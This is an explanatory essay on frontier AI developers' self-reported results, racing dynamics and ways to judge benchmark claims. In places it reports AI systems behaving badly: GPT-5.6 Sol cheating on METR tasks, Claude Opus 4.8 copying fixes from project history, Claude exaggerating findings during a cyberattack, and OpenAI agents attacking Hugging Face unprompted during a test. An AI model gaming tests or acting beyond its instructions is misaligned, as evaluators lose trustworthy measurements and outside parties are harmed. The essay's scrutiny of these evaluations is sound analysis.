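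Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish safety information when they release a new model and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with penalties for failing to do so. System cards from before then are better evidence of voluntary openness, although some of the companies had already promised governments that they would publish such information. Candour can also benefit a company. Readers may trust its other claims more if it admits several faults, and admitting a mistake can spare it embarrassment. OpenAI withdrew its First Proof claim for problem 2 after outsiders had raised doubts, when defending the claim would have been embarrassing.

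An incident report can also serve as a demonstration. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a group that it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The report was embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety, but it also showed that Claude could do much of a skilled attacker's work. Anthropic added that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have login details that didn't work, which a company that wanted only to advertise the model's abilities would have left out.

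The more persuasive cases are failures that nobody outside the company would have discovered. In June 2025 Anthropic published an account of Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic had no obvious duty to report this, but publishing it did the company little harm, since the losses were small and Anthropic wasn't selling Claude as a shopkeeper. A failure on a task that Anthropic's customers pay for would be a harder test of its openness.

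## Whether demonstrations speed up the race

Competition affects what developers publish, and what they publish may also affect the competition. The argument that demonstrations make AI development faster or more dangerous has four steps:

1. A demonstration shows that something is possible.
2. Rivals and investors learn from it.
3. They then spend more, or take less care, than they would have done otherwise.
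4. Development becomes faster or riskier as a result.

A demonstration may not speed up the race. A rival may already know that the capability is possible, or may learn from the demonstration that it is too far behind to compete. A company that announces spending after a demonstration may also have planned that spending beforehand.

OpenAI's o1 is a good example of the first two steps. In September 2024 OpenAI used it to show that models do much better at mathematics and programming if they reason at length before answering. The company hid most of the reasoning and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, which matched o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek credited OpenAI with introducing the approach. It might have developed the approach without o1, but a company that knows an approach works can put staff and computers into it with less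 risk of wasting them.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why rivals might take less care. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
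| *s* | The team's chosen level of safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |
| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (a rival's success is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team chooses the level of safety, *s*, that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The team with the highest score, its capability *c* minus *s*, wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more and a team gains relatively little by reducing safety.

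In an example with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety, because skimping on it would add too little to their chance of winning. If each knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety at half that value. The stronger team then wins with a safety of 0.75 and a 25% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To match that score, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises the risk of disaster to 70%.

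The paper's formulas give the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities. The first row below uses the same settings as the example:

| Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but they note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, as the last row illustrates. This exception matters here because frontier developers test their own models and so already have private knowledge. A demonstration moves them towards public knowledge, which can raise or lower the risk.

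The model leaves out customers, regulators and any chance to change course during the race. It also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A real company whose product causes an accident may lose more than its rivals, which gives it another reason to be careful.

### When information makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology. Its "decisiveness" setting, *m*, controls how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

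In this model, public information makes states compete less when it reveals a wide capability gap, but makes them cut safety to get ahead when it reveals a narrow one. In the paper's main example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and high enmity, public information is safer until *m*, which sets how much small leads matter, reaches about 6. At that setting, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Above it, public information is more dangerous.

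It isn't clear whether a small lead can decide the race between AI companies. None has so far. The leader on Epoch AI's index has changed often since early 2024, and companies that fell behind kept selling models and often regained the lead. Small leads could become decisive if AI begins to speed up its own development enough for an early lead to grow. But a developer that convinces rivals that the next few months will settle the race gives them a reason to cut corners, even if the developer is wrong.

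Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would stop competing, but the US Air Force already believed it was behind, and the country built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite Sputnik was a real demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

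In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader can sometimes reduce the risk by sharing some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue another technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A demonstration that helps such a laggard catch up could therefore be dangerous even if the demonstrated result is harmless.

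In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second makes players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is in a player's own interest. Part of its argument is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, so it already knew such systems were possible. It learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted to use one, and that a small rival could win them over first.

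Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described internal slides in which Google planned to speed up its review process and said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releases. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, presented a chatbot for its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

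Google's launch of Bard is unusually direct evidence that a rival's product led a developer to accept more risk. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees had asked the company not to launch it, and that the head of Google's responsible-AI team had overruled a risk assessment that said Bard wasn't ready. She replied that the decision had not been hers alone and that she had added risks to the assessment. The worst consequences at the time were mostly false answers and embarrassment, so the episode doesn't show that Google would have treated a more dangerous system the same way.

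ChatGPT was also a product that millions of people could use, while most of the demonstrations covered so far were scores, proofs or software. No benchmark record alone has caused a comparable public reorganisation.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download on 20 January 2025 and described how it had trained the model. Within days, researchers elsewhere began trying to reproduce the method, which they could not have done from a benchmark score alone.

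The most quoted figure, a training cost of $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said in the report that the total left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that his company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the usual fall in prices.

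On 27 January the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier and released R1 a week earlier, but its app had just reached the top of Apple's download chart. Investors apparently reacted to the attention DeepSeek was getting as much as to what it had published.

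After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised to "pull up some releases", which is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to respond. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but this is weak evidence that it sped up, because Altman had said two weeks earlier, before R1 came out, that the model was about two weeks away.

Spending on chips went up after R1's release, although the fall in Nvidia's shares had implied that cheap models would reduce it. Within three weeks of the release, Meta had announced plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Nadella suggested that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. The companies must have prepared most of these plans before R1, so the figures show only that R1 didn't lead them to spend less.

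### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was the company reacting to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to strong reviews and high benchmark scores. On 1 December, according to The Wall Street Journal, Altman declared a "code red" of his own and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay work on advertising, shopping and health.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for the release date, because OpenAI had been preparing the model for some time. As with o3-mini, the rival's result clearly affected OpenAI's priorities, but its effect on the model is uncertain.

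A rumour had a faster effect in September 2026, when it prompted the work that led to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But OpenAI also gave its internal model's sudden improvement as a reason for the work, so it might have tried such problems soon anyway.

### Computing power, capital and the steady trend

Computing power and money may explain the pace of progress better than any announcement. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies plan data centres and order chips long in advance, so a rival's score can't change how much computing power they will have next month.

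Epoch's capabilities index is compatible with this view. Its top score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear break in the trend after o3, R1, Gemini 3 or any other single demonstration.

Scores on Epoch's index can't settle whether demonstrations speed up the race, because nobody can observe the same years without the demonstrations. Important results have appeared every few weeks, which could keep the pace high without producing a visible jump. Investment also takes years to have an effect, so money that investors committed after ChatGPT would have raised scores gradually and much later. If a demonstration led a rival to release its next model a few weeks early, the change would be too small to detect in the index, because the effect on the leading score would be well within Epoch's uncertainty about a single model.

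Capital isn't an independent explanation either, since investors pay for data centres partly because demonstrations persuade them that the next models will be worth having. A steady index provides no evidence about safety, because a company could keep improving at the same rate while spending less time on tests.

In the documented cases, rivals' results changed developers' priorities within weeks and, in Google's case, its attitude to risk. But there is no good measurement of how much such results have changed the overall pace of development.

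### Anthropic's changing position on the frontier

Anthropic's early policy assumed that demonstrations could accelerate the race. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said that it generally didn't publish research that would advance capabilities, and that it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic's restraint left a rival to release the first widely used chatbot, ChatGPT, that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

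According to the same document, a company worried about AI would still build it because some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, and researchers need access to those models to study them. By 2024, Claude 3 Opus was at the top of Epoch's index.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives another argument for leading, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that if a successful company adopts a responsible practice, competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in it. But he acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

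In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

When capabilities are public, the leading team in the 2013 model behaves in much the same way, taking only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Defenders of the change can argue that a company that pauses alone lets a less careful developer take the lead. But the promise to pause then lapses when the race is closest, which is when teams in the model have the strongest incentive to cut corners.

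### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Seven months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being instructed to. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he argued, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

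Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators at every frontier developer with access similar to an employee's, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, an example of the copying Amodei had predicted.

Elon Musk also backed Anthropic's CEO, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, there would be fewer demonstrations, but the race would continue inside the companies.

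In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation, including a 60- to 90-day wait before developers could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch's index, so the delay could cause Anthropic to lose ground to competitors. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

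In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei's concern is genuine but that it matters less to Amodei than his commercial ambitions, since it didn't lead him to delay selling shares. Karpf also objects that the proposals favour Anthropic, which he thought was winning the race. He argues that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines, while evaluators who depend on a company's permission may end up seeking jobs there.

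In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in front, but it doesn't refute his point that a leader has more influence.

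Other critics want to stop AI development rather than slow it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed, with Senator Bernie Sanders, banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and the world would lose the benefits. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. His objection about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause by one company or country, and weaker against a verifiable pause joined by every important developer.

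### Warning governments in time

Demonstrations may also help governments prepare. A legislature is unlikely to act against a danger it hasn't heard of, and Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI is moving much faster than political institutions can. Claude Mythos Preview was announced but withheld, which gave software developers some time to repair flaws before similar models became common. If AI developers kept such results secret, rivals might learn less, but so would the officials responsible for hospitals, banks and power stations.

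Governments don't necessarily respond to a warning by slowing down. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, President Donald Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries" and said American companies needed to compete to win. He also rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chinese state media described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But the White House agreed with China that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and published an accord with AI companies that supported outside evaluators.

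A developer could instead show a result to a government in confidence, as companies already do when they let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release. This would warn officials while telling rivals little. But voters, independent researchers and most legislators would not see the evidence, and they may be the people who have to persuade a government to act.

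## How to judge a self-reported result

The cases so far suggest eight questions to ask when a company reports a result about its own system. Readers can often answer the early ones from the announcement alone, but they usually need evidence from outside the company to answer the later ones.

1. What exactly did the company claim?
2. Which model, harness and budget produced the result?
3. How many attempts were there, and what did the company leave out?
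4. Who scored the result, and by what rule?
5. Could the system have known the answers?
6. How large is the error?
7. Has anyone without a stake repeated the result?
8. Does the task stand for the ability named in the headline?

A result can be sound even if several answers are missing, but readers should then draw narrower conclusions from it.

### Wording, conditions and attempts

A reader can judge a result more easily by rewriting its headline as a full sentence that names the model, the task and the measure. OpenAI staff described the same ten Erdős problems as "listed as open", which was true, and as "previously unsolved", which was false.

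If the rewritten sentence doesn't name the model, customers can't find out later whether they are getting the one that earned the score. Unless it also states the harness and budget, nobody can fairly compare the score with a rival's. Changing only the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum effort.

The number of attempts matters because the best of many scores tends to be too high, as the arithmetic for Meta's 27 private Chatbot Arena models showed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, is an example of fuller reporting. Claude designed proteins for 15 targets, most of which researchers already use as benchmarks. Both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 had an overall hit rate above 20%. Anthropic could have published only the best target, but it reported rates for single targets that ranged from 90% down to 0%. It also linked to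 the prompt it gave Claude, so others can try the same thing.

An outside company, Adaptyv Bio, provided the laboratory. Its machines turn each design into DNA, make the protein without living cells, and test it. Adaptyv sells this service and benefits from the publicity, but a laboratory test is less open to generous grading than an essay is.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it counted cheating. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

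METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, which in simple form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

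For a strong model, the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, because it succeeds on most of the short ones. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this means breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes. R&D World gives the three results:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Sol's estimated time horizon |
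|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Both larger estimates also extrapolate well past the longest tasks in the set. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

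According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A developer scoring its own model could have published the largest figure and accurately described the scoring rule in a footnote that few readers would have noticed.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks show how a score can be wrong even when the developer reports it honestly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real faults in open-source programs, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. OpenAI helped make the benchmark standard when it released the human-reviewed set in August 2024, but stopped using it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the benchmark was increasingly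 contaminated. The faults and their fixes are public, so models may have trained on them.

The audit also found that some tests rejected correct repairs. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that were hard for o3. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

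Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the record at the time, 80.9%, could have been too high or too low. The two problems also interact. If a test accepts only one answer and the task doesn't specify it, a model that has seen the answer will pass, while a model that is better at programming but hasn't seen it may fail.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Within months it audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks came from real software projects and were often too strict, too vague or misleading. For instance, a test might require a class name that the task never mentions.

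OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were copying the fix from the project's history of changes.

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved (Hyrax 2026, a company blog). When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell by a similar amount.

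The smaller drop suggests that looking up an answer doesn't prove a model needed it. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the restrictions lowered it by only 14. If nothing else changed, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fixes. The remaining 73.0% is still suspicious, because if 30% of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly, an honest score could not exceed 70%. Either some of the broken tasks can be passed honestly, or the model remembered fixes from training.

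### How much of a difference is chance

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the April version of Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. This difference is weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were distributed at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more successes would occur 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37).

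Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real. With ten attempts each, the newer version would have needed nine successes against the older version's three (*p* ≈ 0.02). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Three and six successes alone are weak evidence of an improvement, although a high *p*-value doesn't show that the versions were equal.

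Time horizon estimates have wide ranges even when cheating isn't a problem. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so a rival with an estimated horizon of 4 hours would not clearly be ahead.

### Repeating a result

When outsiders repeat a company's test, they can find that it used unusual settings, chose a lucky run or made a mistake. In the earlier cases, outside testers reproduced most published coding scores for released models, but Epoch AI measured 10% for the released o3 on FrontierMath, where OpenAI had reported 25%. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that CAIS staff reproduced OpenAI's reported numbers for GPT-5.4, with OpenAI's own coding agent as the harness, before testing other models.

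CAIS's matching score is good evidence that OpenAI reported its own score accurately. But a careful rerun of a faulty test should produce the same misleading score, and OpenAI later found that about 30% of this benchmark's tasks were broken.

Outsiders can't rerun an internal model, but for its proofs, certification in Lean takes the place of a second run.

### From the task to the headline

Even an accurate score on a sound test may not measure the ability named in the headline. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About half relied on vague or disputed definitions of the ability being tested, such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

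One way to check validity is to ask what else could have produced the same score. On SWE-bench Pro, a model could pass by writing a good fix, copying an old one or remembering one, and only the first shows programming skill. Another way is to look at what the tasks leave out. METR's tasks are software problems with clear goals, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean a model can do 11 hours of a manager's work, or even of a programmer's work when the goal is unclear.

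### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system. CRISPR is a natural defence in bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Anthropic told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. The arrangement occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and it resembles part of CRISPR. Anthropic named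 it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

Anthropic's announcement of an enzyme system makes three claims that need different evidence: the system is new, Claude found it on its own, and it might become a gene-editing tool. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting, quotes Dario Amodei writing that Anthropic suspected "a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards. Amodei was more careful at the United Nations the same day, calling the finding "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

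The laboratory evidence falls well short of demonstrating gene editing. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two checks. Data from another team's 2022 experiment showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection. Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme works, or that it uses these RNAs to make DNA. Anthropic says the system's function is still unknown.

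Claude's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed the number of agents, hours and tokens (210 million), but not the exact prompts, although it had published its prompt for the protein designs. Its scientists also gave Claude five example enzymes to start from. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin wrote on his laboratory's blog that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. They could have influenced the search through the examples they chose and the reports they followed up. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw a real change, because Claude had to use its own judgement about what was interesting.

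The most serious challenge is that the systems may already have been known. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years. They had used Claude for about three of those years, and Mestre had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the systems. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that journalists saw messages, figures and other records that appear to support his account. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many people in the field knew about Mestre's systems.

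Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, and that Claude had not trained on any user transcripts, nor could its biologists see them. This denial is firmer than OpenAI's in the Navier–Stokes dispute, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data had helped its models. Outsiders can't verify either statement without the training records. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't prove Anthropic had used his work. He thought it more likely that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

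Some of that knowledge was probably public. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes he found, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. Goel also notes that scientists had already identified the enzyme, so the dispute is mainly about the repeats and the unknown protein. Mestre says his team found both more than a year before Anthropic, partly by analysing the same 2022 data, but hadn't published the findings.

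His account weakens the claim of novelty, but it also strengthens the evidence that the system exists, because a second group found much the same thing. He considers these systems rare and hard to recognise, so Claude's search also looks like a real achievement if Claude did not have his data. But "novel" is accurate only in the sense that nobody had published the finding. On the available evidence, Claude picked out a real and poorly understood system with an unknown amount of human guidance, and the system's use for gene editing is a guess. No outside laboratory is known to have repeated the work, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

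### What happened to the earlier claims

The table sets the enzyme announcement beside the main cases from earlier sections.

| Claim | What outsiders could examine | Who checked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI | Scores, number of samples and estimated cost | ARC Prize, which ran the test | Stood for the preview; the released model scored lower |
| o3 on FrontierMath | A range of scores | Epoch AI, using the released model | Never confirmed; the released model scored about 10% |
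| Llama 4 Maverick's Arena rating | Over 2,000 match-ups | Arena | The released version came 32nd, not second |
| Olympiad gold-medal scores | The proofs | Former medallists and Olympiad coordinators | Stood |
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | The papers it had found | Thomas Bloom | OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted the claim |
| OpenAI's First Proof attempts | The proofs | Outside mathematicians | OpenAI withdrew one of six |
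| Unit-distance result | The proof | Outside mathematicians, before publication | Stood |
| Claude's C compiler | All the code and its history | Anyone who ran it | It worked, with serious faults |
| Claude Mythos Preview | System card and fixed flaws | AISI, partners and contractors | Attack skills confirmed; many severity ratings too high |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D | Summary figures | No outside check of the 26% | METR separately found that progress had sped up |
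| Navier–Stokes proof | Paper and Lean code | Mathematicians | Theorem widely accepted; credit in dispute |
| Riemann hypothesis proof | Lean code | Two Lean organisations | Certified |
| ART enzyme system | Unreviewed paper | Outside biologists, by reading it | Novelty and independence in dispute |

In several of the disputed cases, the result was genuine but the description of it was wrong. People had voted for a version of Maverick, and GPT-5 had found ten papers. Outsiders noticed such mistakes within days when they could examine the model, the code or the papers. They have had much less success checking claims about how a company got its result.

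### Outside checking by December 2026

Organised checks of frontier models mostly cover dangers, so a company's advertised scores often get no official scrutiny. The UK's AISI could test Mythos Preview thoroughly, but companies give it access voluntarily, and it concentrates on security and other serious risks. NIST's new testing programme in the United States uses held-out problems, but it can't measure performance on tasks it doesn't include.

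OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's posts on both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. This requirement could affect what readers learn. The Sol post was unflattering, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't block every unwelcome finding, but readers can't see what changed during the review.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see more than outside evaluators, but a company that admits them voluntarily can stop doing so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. METR was able to include unreleased models in its estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published version omits most of its strongest evidence.

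The White House accord of 29 September supports outside auditors at six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company would face no penalty under it for choosing a lenient auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but that is more than a year away, and the lead on Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks. An audit of a company's safety procedures also might not include rerunning its benchmarks.

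The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are for enforcing the Act and investigating serious risks, and the Commission must protect trade secrets, so it might not publish what it finds. The powers may also not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe.
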